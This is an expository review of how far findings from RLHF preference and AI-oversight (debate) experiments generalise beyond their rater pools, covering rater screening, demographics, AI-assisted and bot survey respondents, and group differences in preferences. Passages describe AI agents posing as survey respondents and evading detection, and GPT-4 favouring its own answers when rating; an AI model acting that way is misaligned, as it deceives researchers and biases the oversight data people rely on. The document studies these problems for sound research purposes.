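# How far findings from human-feedback experiments generalise beyond their participant pools

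## What human-feedback experiments measure and what generalising means

In human-feedback experiments, people judge what an AI system has written. Developers use these judgments to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave as people want, a goal called alignment. Other researchers use them to test ways of supervising AI. The conclusions tend to be about people in general, but the participants are usually contractors, students or members of online panels, and often number only a few dozen. Whether a conclusion holds for people who did not take part is a question of external validity, which statisticians and epidemiologists have long studied in medical trials and surveys.

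Human-feedback experiments come in two main kinds. In a preference study, a human rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. In an oversight study, a human judge tries to work out which answer is correct, often with help from an AI. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count the judge's mistakes. A preference study has no answer key, so its results are the raters' choices.

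### Preference studies and the training pipeline

Developers use raters' choices to rank models against each other and to train them. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and well-documented example of RLHF.

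1. Raters compare answers. For InstructGPT about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.
2. The developers combine the choices of raters who saw the same answers, for instance by majority vote. OpenAI largely did without this step: to save money, it had a single contractor label most comparisons.
3. The developers train a reward model on the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and the answer with the higher score is the one it predicts raters will prefer.
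4. The developers adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model they started with.

In the fourth step, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, applying whatever it had learned about their tastes to answers they never saw. Developers now often use feedback from AI models as well as from people.

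Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, so raters' choices can determine only the differences between scores. Training estimates these differences from the choices. If raters picked A in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

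As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. If half the raters in a pool choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, A wins 60% of comparisons overall and the fitted difference is again 0.41. That number understates how much the first half likes A and puts A ahead for the second half, who mostly choose B.

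A recorded choice may also not always reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So deciding which raters to keep can change the result even within a study's own participant pool.

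### Oversight studies

A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is true will struggle to judge which is better. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided. Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong.

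Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Each judge picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns a side, and picked again. The team collected 507 judgments across five such experiments with people.

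The two kinds of study can overlap in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label rewards, so a judge's verdict replaces the rater's choice in ordinary RLHF.

### Pool, target population and setting

The pool is the people who took part, which can be a narrower group than the people a study recruited. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that some raters fail attention checks or give up midway, and some may decline to rate highly sensitive material. If the missing raters would have answered differently from those who stay, their absence shifts the result.

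*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework from drug research, defines the target population as "the group to whom researchers wish to apply study results". Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are older and more often female, while the crowdworkers who rate it tend to be younger and better educated than the public.

The right target population depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then they need to match only the designers. They may supply evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, they need expertise but don't have to be typical of any group; if it is about what a community finds offensive, they need to resemble that community. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf how a system should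 behave, and for that Coyne thinks the selection must be random or representative. Forty screened contractors could extend the designers' judgment well but would have no claim to decide for the public. In an oversight study, the natural target is whoever will eventually supervise the AI, which may be a company's trained staff rather than the public.

The setting is everything about the task other than the people: the instructions, the interface, the time limit, the pay and the available answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, fatigue and interface design, alongside culture and expertise, among the things that human judgments vary with. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their contractors' preferences reflected the instructions, being paid for the work, and who had given them the work. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who therefore determined much of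 what the contractors judged.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim about a level states how much or how often. For example, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. The margin covers chance variation in the sample but not differences between these contractors and other people, and a larger sample of similar people would not fix that. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, describes a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully run online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

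A ranking can hold in a new population even if the win rate changes, since "model A beats model B" requires only that A wins more than half the time there. From worst to best, InstructGPT's raters ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt, a version trained on human-written examples, and the versions trained on comparisons. An 85% win rate can fall a good deal before such an order changes, but a narrow lead is less safe. In the divided pool described earlier, A wins 60% overall because half the raters choose it 90% of the time and half 30%. In a population where the group that likes A makes up only a fifth, A wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of comparisons and loses to B, even though each group's preferences are unchanged.

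The third kind is a claim about an effect, where one method or condition changes the outcome relative to another. Carro and colleagues made such a claim when they found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not rise after consultancy. The claim depends on what the method is compared with, so "debate helps" may be true against one alternative and unproven against another. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no overall advantage for its oversight methods over open consultancy, in which judges consult a capable model, and its authors knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model that had shown one.

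Finally, a study may claim that a model trained on these raters suits other people. This claim is the hardest to support, because the reward model has to predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on, and the language model trained on its scores then has to please them. Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model by dividing their raters into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. It predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups belonged to one team of contractors, so the test is weak evidence about people unlike them.

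### Levels can differ where effects do not, and the reverse

An effect modifier is a trait of people or settings that changes the size of an effect. The invented figures below, which give the percentage of questions that judges answer correctly, show why it matters whether a trait is an effect modifier. The participant pool is half novices and half experts, and the target population is one-fifth novices and four-fifths experts.

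| | Novices | Experts | Pool | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal effects** | | | | |
| Unaided | 50 | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| With debate | 60 | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Effect of debate | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| **Unequal effects** | | | | |
| Unaided | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| With debate | 80 | 50 | 65 | 56 |
| Effect of debate | +20 | −10 | +5 | −4 |

In the equal-effects example, the pool's accuracy differs from the target population's by 6 points, but the study's estimate of how much debate adds is exactly right for that population. In the unequal-effects example, the study reaches the opposite of the correct conclusion about debate for the target population. A researcher who compared only unaided accuracy would miss this error, because the two groups score the same without debate.

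*Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) explains that whether a trait counts as an effect modifier also depends on the scale. In the upper half of the table, debate raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in both groups. Measured as the share of errors removed, however, the effect is larger for experts: their error rate falls by a third (from 30% to 20%), while novices' falls by a fifth (from 50% to 40%). Researchers who report "the same effect in both groups" therefore have to say which scale they used.

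Chiolero reports that public health researchers commonly consider a representative sample necessary for estimating levels but less critical for estimating effects. He calls this distinction debatable because modifiers can bias either kind of estimate. One of his examples is the UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 volunteers who were healthier and better educated than the population they came from. When other researchers weighted the volunteers to resemble that population, nearly all the associations they examined changed, and some reversed direction. These were associations between traits, not effects from a randomised experiment, so the comparison is loose, but they show that an unrepresentative sample can distort more than averages.

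If an effect were the same for every person, findings from any participant pool would generalise. In *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, Breen and Pan (2026) think constant effects are likely only in some of the natural sciences.

### The condition for carrying a result over

Generalising a result from a pool to a target population has two requirements. Researchers must have measured every trait that both changes the result and differs between the pool and the target population. The pool must also include people with every combination of those traits found in the target population. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, state these requirements formally for effects. They use "generalisability" when the population studied lies wholly within the target population and "transportability" when it lies at least partly outside, but the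 requirements are similar in both cases.

Breen and Pan illustrate the reasoning with a car maker that tests a training programme in one factory. The programme raises productivity on average, but by less for older workers, and the company wants to know how well it would work in a second factory where the ages are very different. It can estimate this by averaging the effects found at each age, weighted by the share of workers of that age in the second factory. The weighting formulas for rater pools follow the same idea. The estimate is right only if workers of the same age gain equally in both factories. If the second factory employs people in their sixties and the first had none, the company has no measured effect for them and has to guess.

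A trait limits how far a result generalises only if it both changes the result and differs between the pool and the target population. If sex does not influence a result, a pool that is four-fifths men does not bias it. Expertise can have a large influence and still need no correction if the pool and target contain the same mix of experts. More traits usually matter for a level than for an effect, because anything that shifts people's answers can change a level, while only traits that modify the effect can change an effect. A random sample of the target population meets the condition without researchers having to list these traits, but few human-feedback studies have one.

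For rater pools, Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same content the same spread of ratings in the study and in deployment. This is a strong assumption when the study records only age, sex and education. A crowdworker and a patient can match on all three and still disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice is reassuring or glib. The patient's illness may explain the disagreement, but the study did not record it. Researchers can compare the traits they measured, but Breen and Pan note that no test can fully rule out an unmeasured modifier.

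Findings also have to generalise from the experimental setting to the real one. Breen and Pan describe a study of hiring in Milwaukee by the sociologists Pager and Quillian. Employers who read a short description of an applicant said they were equally likely to hire him whether he was white or Black. But when the researchers sent young men to apply for real jobs at 350 businesses, 34% of the white applicants without a criminal record got a callback, compared with 14% of the Black applicants without one. Breen and Pan attribute the mismatch between what employers said and what they did to the task, because a stated intention about a hypothetical applicant was a poor substitute for a decision about a real one. Weighting the employers differently would not have corrected this mismatch.

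## Who the raters are and how they are selected

Raters usually go through several rounds of selection before a study uses their choices. A vendor or online platform finds them, the researchers test and train them, and poor performers leave. Most of these steps favour people who judge as the researchers do, so the final pool can be more uniform than the applicants.

### From recruitment to retention

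Developers often buy ratings from labelling companies. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the labelling company Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Nathan Lambert (2026), in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical small contract. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, then the vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more ratings from the early batches than from the later ones. Skilled raters are scarce, so developers have to book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead. At this stage, the pool consists of people who want online contract work at the pay offered and are available through the vendor at the time.

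OpenAI then tested the InstructGPT candidates. Ouyang and colleagues looked at four things:

- how often a candidate flagged the same texts as sensitive as the researchers did
- how often a candidate ranked answers the way the researchers did
- how well a candidate wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups a candidate felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for

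OpenAI selected raters using rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for writing, but the final choice was subjective. It also asked candidates to assess their own knowledge of different cultural groups, because it could not legally hire on demographic criteria. Since candidates assessed themselves, this question may have selected for confidence as much as for knowledge.

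Agreement tests can change a pool considerably. Suppose half the applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons, and the other half, whose tastes are a little different, agree on 70%. A 20-question test with a pass mark of 15 admits 80% of the first group and 42% of the second, so the first group makes up about two-thirds of those who pass. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 75, the first group makes up about 85%. The longer test measures agreement more accurately, so it leaves a less varied pool.

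Training has a similar effect. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. New raters practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the lowest performers during the project. Raters' preferences could otherwise differ from the researchers', as in an earlier project where raters liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

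Stiennon and colleagues wanted raters to apply the researchers' own idea of a good summary, so it made sense to select people who agreed with them. Selecting for agreement makes much less sense when raters are supposed to show what the public wants, because it removes people with different tastes along with careless ones.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of carelessness. On one set of summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of the researchers might therefore have failed a test that required 75% agreement with a colleague. Leaving out the raters who agreed least did not improve the reward model, although hiring and firing had probably removed the worst raters by then. Screening did not make InstructGPT's raters more consistent with each other either. They agreed 73% of the time, compared with 77%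 for a group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a test.

Some newer projects also select among the finished ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Their average is 0, a tie, but the filter keeps only −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records a clear win for the first answer. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and partly credit this filtering, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the original raters agreed.

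### Nationality, age and education

OpenAI invited the raters in both of its studies to fill in a voluntary, anonymous survey. For InstructGPT, 19 of about 40 replied.

| | Summarisation study, 2020 (21 replies) | InstructGPT, 2022 (19 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Main nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Age | 43% aged 20–29, 24% aged 30–39, none 60 or over | 26% aged 18–24, 47% aged 25–34, none 65 or over |
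| University degree | 85% | 89% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |

Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos together made up only 39% of those who gave a nationality. They seem to have counted Bangladeshi raters as Southeast Asian, although Bangladesh is in South Asia. The survey's published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, which may explain the mistake.

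The InstructGPT nationality percentages appear to describe just 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Replies from the contractors who did not respond could easily change that mix. The survey also counted people rather than ratings, so a contractor who made thousands of comparisons counted as much as one who made a few. The age and education figures are more informative because they are so lopsided. Both groups were young and much better educated than the general public.

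HelpSteer3 had a far larger pool of more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, but who did the rating depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Extra entry requirement | Where the most raters were |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | Software engineering work | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
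| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

For general prompts, 85% of raters were in three mainly English-speaking countries, so the figure of 77 countries is misleading. The multilingual raters were more varied, but they had to explain their choices in English, which would exclude people who speak only Chinese or Korean.

This division of work also makes the tasks hard to compare. Multilingual raters often gave scores near a tie, while the others more often rated one answer clearly better. The multilingual raters came from Translated and the rest from Scale AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that Translated may have trained its raters to be more cautious, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. Since neither vendor's raters did the other's tasks, the data can't show which explanation is right.

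### Online panels and public voting sites

Researchers can also recruit from paid online panels such as Prolific. If a study accepts whoever is available, its participants can differ considerably from the panel's members. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) opened a survey to Prolific members in the US, the UK and Canada without demographic quotas. UK residents made up 71% of the 2,500 participants but 32% of the active members in those countries. Members with fewer than 100 approved submissions were also underrepresented, so experienced survey-takers had disproportionate influence on the results.

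Quality control can add another round of selection. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the "high quality" participants to the main one. This should reduce careless answers, but researchers would need to compare those invited back with those left out to learn who else it removes.

On public sites such as Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Nobody screens these voters for agreement with researchers, and they may resemble chatbot users more closely than contractors do. But they choose to take part, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots probably vote more than people who want help with an email. More votes would not correct this skew, just as 250,000 weekly responses did not correct the bias in the Facebook vaccine survey.

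### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) checked public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, against ten questions, including how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The companies mostly explained what kind of ratings they collected, but gave few details about how they chose and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not disclosing how the companies collected human feedback. Open models were little better documented in 2026. According to Lambert, nobody had released all the human preference data for an open model along with the methods used to collect it.

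AI has also replaced some human rating, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many new teams skip human data because it is expensive and difficult to collect, and Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on AI-generated data. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

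When an AI model does the rating, it is still unclear whose preferences the ratings reflect. Developers typically write the criteria and have the model apply them, which gives the developers' own views more weight. The model may also be biased. GPT-4, which labelled two well-known preference datasets, tends to rate its own answers above others.

### Participants who use AI

A study can also collect AI feedback unintentionally when participants ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions these members made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the members used ChatGPT in at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. 5% of the members accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

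Participants also use AI to answer the kinds of questions that preference studies ask. Among the assisted submissions, 55% used AI for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or evaluation, and 53% used it for a closed format, such as a choice or rating. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended questions. Researchers had little success catching assisted work, approving 99.6% of it for payment, including all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

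The 1% figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and it may be too low for preference work. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing long answers can be both. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, but three-quarters of the members also used another AI service more than once a month. The figure could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more help from it than other panel members do.

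Studies of particular tasks and platforms have found much higher rates of AI use. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants in total and found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Their countermeasures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

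The damage depends on how many ratings come from AI and how much its choices differ from people's. If people choose answer A with probability $p$, the AI chooses it with probability $q$, and a share $c$ of the ratings come from the AI, the study will record a win rate of

$$(1-c)\,p + c\,q$$

Suppose people are evenly split between two models and the AI always picks model A. If 1% of ratings come from the AI, A wins 50.5% of comparisons, which hardly matters. At 30%, A wins 65%. AI assistance can also shrink estimated effects. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance with 10% of answers reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as one would expect if the assisted answers showed no effect.

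### Automated respondents

A program can also take a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It answered as a person with an assigned age, education and income, kept its answers consistent, and imitated human mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless participants and simple bots. This shows that such programs can pass ordinary checks, but not how many of them are taking surveys.

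Estimates conflict on how many online respondents are automated. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% as automated on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of modern AI. By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that, depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

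Neither study settles the matter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the ten-platform study, employs two of its authors and made the detection tool. The tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys in a trial, but Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test it. The higher estimates may include inattentive humans who failed the tests, since online participants may be more distracted than people in a supervised room. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* also acknowledges that the statistical patterns it treats as possible signs of bots on Prolific were not enough to establish that bots were there.

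Checking the text of answers won't reliably reveal AI use. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, although targeted instructions to the agent could hide individual clues.

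Panel companies say their other safeguards make infiltration difficult. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), Prolific's chief executive Phelim Bradley points to identity verification and bot checks that the company introduced in February 2026. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that an agent on a managed panel would have to build a credible account history and avoid detection across many studies, which Westwood did not test. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, because completing one survey is easier than keeping up a false identity for months.

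This evidence comes from survey panels, so it may not apply to contractors who work for labelling companies. HelpSteer3 banned AI tools and both of its vendors took steps to enforce the ban, but the paper does not report how often raters broke it.

Dishonest or careless people may be a bigger problem than bots. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had several times the effect of AI agents or AI help. Some participants also lie about who they are. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people who trade MTurk worker accounts and take surveys for money while in other countries. If a study records such a person as American, weighting its raters by country will count that person's answers as evidence about Americans.

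## How preferences differ between demographic groups and countries

Raters' age, education and nationality limit how far a finding generalises only if these traits affect what people choose. Researchers have tested this by asking varied groups of people to compare chatbots, choose between answers that express different values, and rate conversations or images for harm. Average differences between demographic groups are mostly small compared with differences between individuals. But small differences can change the ranking of models of similar quality, and groups reach opposite verdicts on some material.

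### Which chatbots people prefer

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 chatbots using the choices of 23,404 people in the US and the UK. The project, HUMAINE, recruited people to fill 22 groups, such as American independents and British people aged 55 or over. Each group combined a country with an age band, an ethnicity or a political affiliation, and made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

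Each participant picked a topic and wrote at least three messages. Each message went to two anonymous chatbots at once, and at the end the participant chose an overall winner or declared a tie. The researchers used these choices to estimate a general score for each chatbot and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted the groups to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini did better with older people and came first among them in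 both countries.

Ranks can make small differences look large. If six chatbots have win rates between 50% and 52%, the last can overtake the other five by gaining three percentage points. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so an average shift of 2.8 places is a poor measure of how much tastes change with age. Magistral's result is harder to explain this way, because it came first among young Americans despite being clearly behind two other chatbots overall.

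All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Prolific would benefit if developers concluded they needed demographically varied raters. The team has published its data, so others can check the analysis.

An earlier project, PRISM, had fewer participants but covered more of the world. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, also through Prolific, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most participants held about six conversations, and the researchers asked them to devote two-thirds of these to their values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

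Some models' ranks changed considerably between regions. Llama 2 7B ranked seventh overall but fourteenth among participants from Asia, while Mistral 7B ranked fourteenth overall but seventh among those from Africa. PaLM 2 ranked second overall but sixth in the US. Chance could explain much of this. The ranking was based on 1,246 people, an average of fewer than 180 for each of the seven regions, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings with no clear favourite among the top ten.

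How well a model did also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but less well when people could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones. HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, so its age differences may partly reflect what people of different ages ask about. This matters to a researcher who wants to apply the age differences to a fixed set of prompts, but not to a developer who wants to know which chatbot older users like.

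Kirk and colleagues also simulated how the choice of raters affects the wider population. In each run, they drew a panel from the US or UK sample, selected the model that the panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone in the sample. Smaller panels more often picked a worse model. In the US, the models picked by panels of 100 men tended to suit the population less well than those picked by mixed panels of 100.

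Panels of 100 White people led to higher average satisfaction than mixed panels across the US population as a whole, but lower satisfaction among people who were not White. One likely reason is that most of the sample was White, so an all-White panel estimated the majority's favourite more precisely.

The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but it means no panel could have chosen a single model that people preferred most of the time.

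### When the answers are too alike to show a difference

People can choose only between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every available reply is secular, religious and non-religious raters have to choose on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and their choices may look the same.

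The team surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out what they would choose from a wider range of answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt came with four answers in the participant's language: two that expressed opposite values, one balanced answer, and the usual answer of the model Llama 3.3 70B.

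The analysis focused on two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. An answer scored 0 or 1 if it favoured one end of a dimension and 0.5 if it was balanced, and each person's score was the average score of the answers they chose. The main analysis excluded cases where people chose the Llama answer.

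In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number clearly held each of the four combinations of values. Nationality therefore poorly predicted what an individual would choose.

The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same prompts varied much less than people did. Nearly all the models' English answers were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, so the models did not cover the preferences of the other 59%. The AI judge that sorted the models' answers was right on 80–91% of answers with known labels. Its mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

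When a model produced four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Suppose 60% of older raters and 30% of younger raters would choose a traditional answer whenever they saw one. If 15% of sets included one, older raters would choose it in 9% of comparisons and younger raters in 4.5%, so a 30-point difference in preference would appear as a 4.5-point difference in their choices.

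Developers usually generate answers independently, by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that more randomness did not reliably produce a wider range of values. They instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes another of the same type less likely. They asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The model can take its earlier answers into account, so it tends not to repeat them.

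With this method, 60% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 53% contained a survival answer. In the invented example, the recorded difference between older and younger raters would rise from 4.5 to 18 points.

The team also tested whether models could learn values from the more varied answers. An AI judge picked the answer that best fitted one value, and the team fine-tuned models on those picks. Models trained on the varied answers expressed the value better than their original versions 70–90% of the time, compared with about half the time, or roughly chance, for models trained on independently generated answers. Having one model write four answers together also worked better than having 21 models write independently. The judge applied each value far more consistently than people would, so the method may work less well with human raters.

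Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. This was not possible with most earlier datasets, which had one rater per prompt.

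Group differences will usually look larger in a study that uses varied answers than in one that uses chatbots' ordinary answers. Current products often don't offer the answer people would choose if they could, so a study of ordinary answers only measures their preferences among what is available.

Newer models still give similar answers. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. Where people split evenly, a single model typically recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average, so comparing several companies' models would not have solved the problem.

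A model's answers can reflect different values in different languages, which complicates comparisons between countries. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave answers closer to traditional and survival values in Hindi. Raters in India and the US who use the same model in their own languages may therefore see different kinds of answer, which could explain some of the difference in their choices.

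### Ratings of safety and harm

Harm ratings are easier to compare between groups when everyone rates the same material. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans rated 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 104. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". A third of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure". A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60–70 ratings from raters in the US and India.

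Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets, with 252 raters in all. Race, gender and age mattered mostly in combination with one another and with the content. For example, race and gender interacted strongly among South Asian and East Asian women. Education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but this finding is based on ten people and needs replication.

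In a conversation that Homan and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The groups are so small that this 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, and because the conversation was chosen as an illustration, it is weak evidence of the typical gap. Among the same raters, women and men differed by only 6 points, at 61% and 55%.

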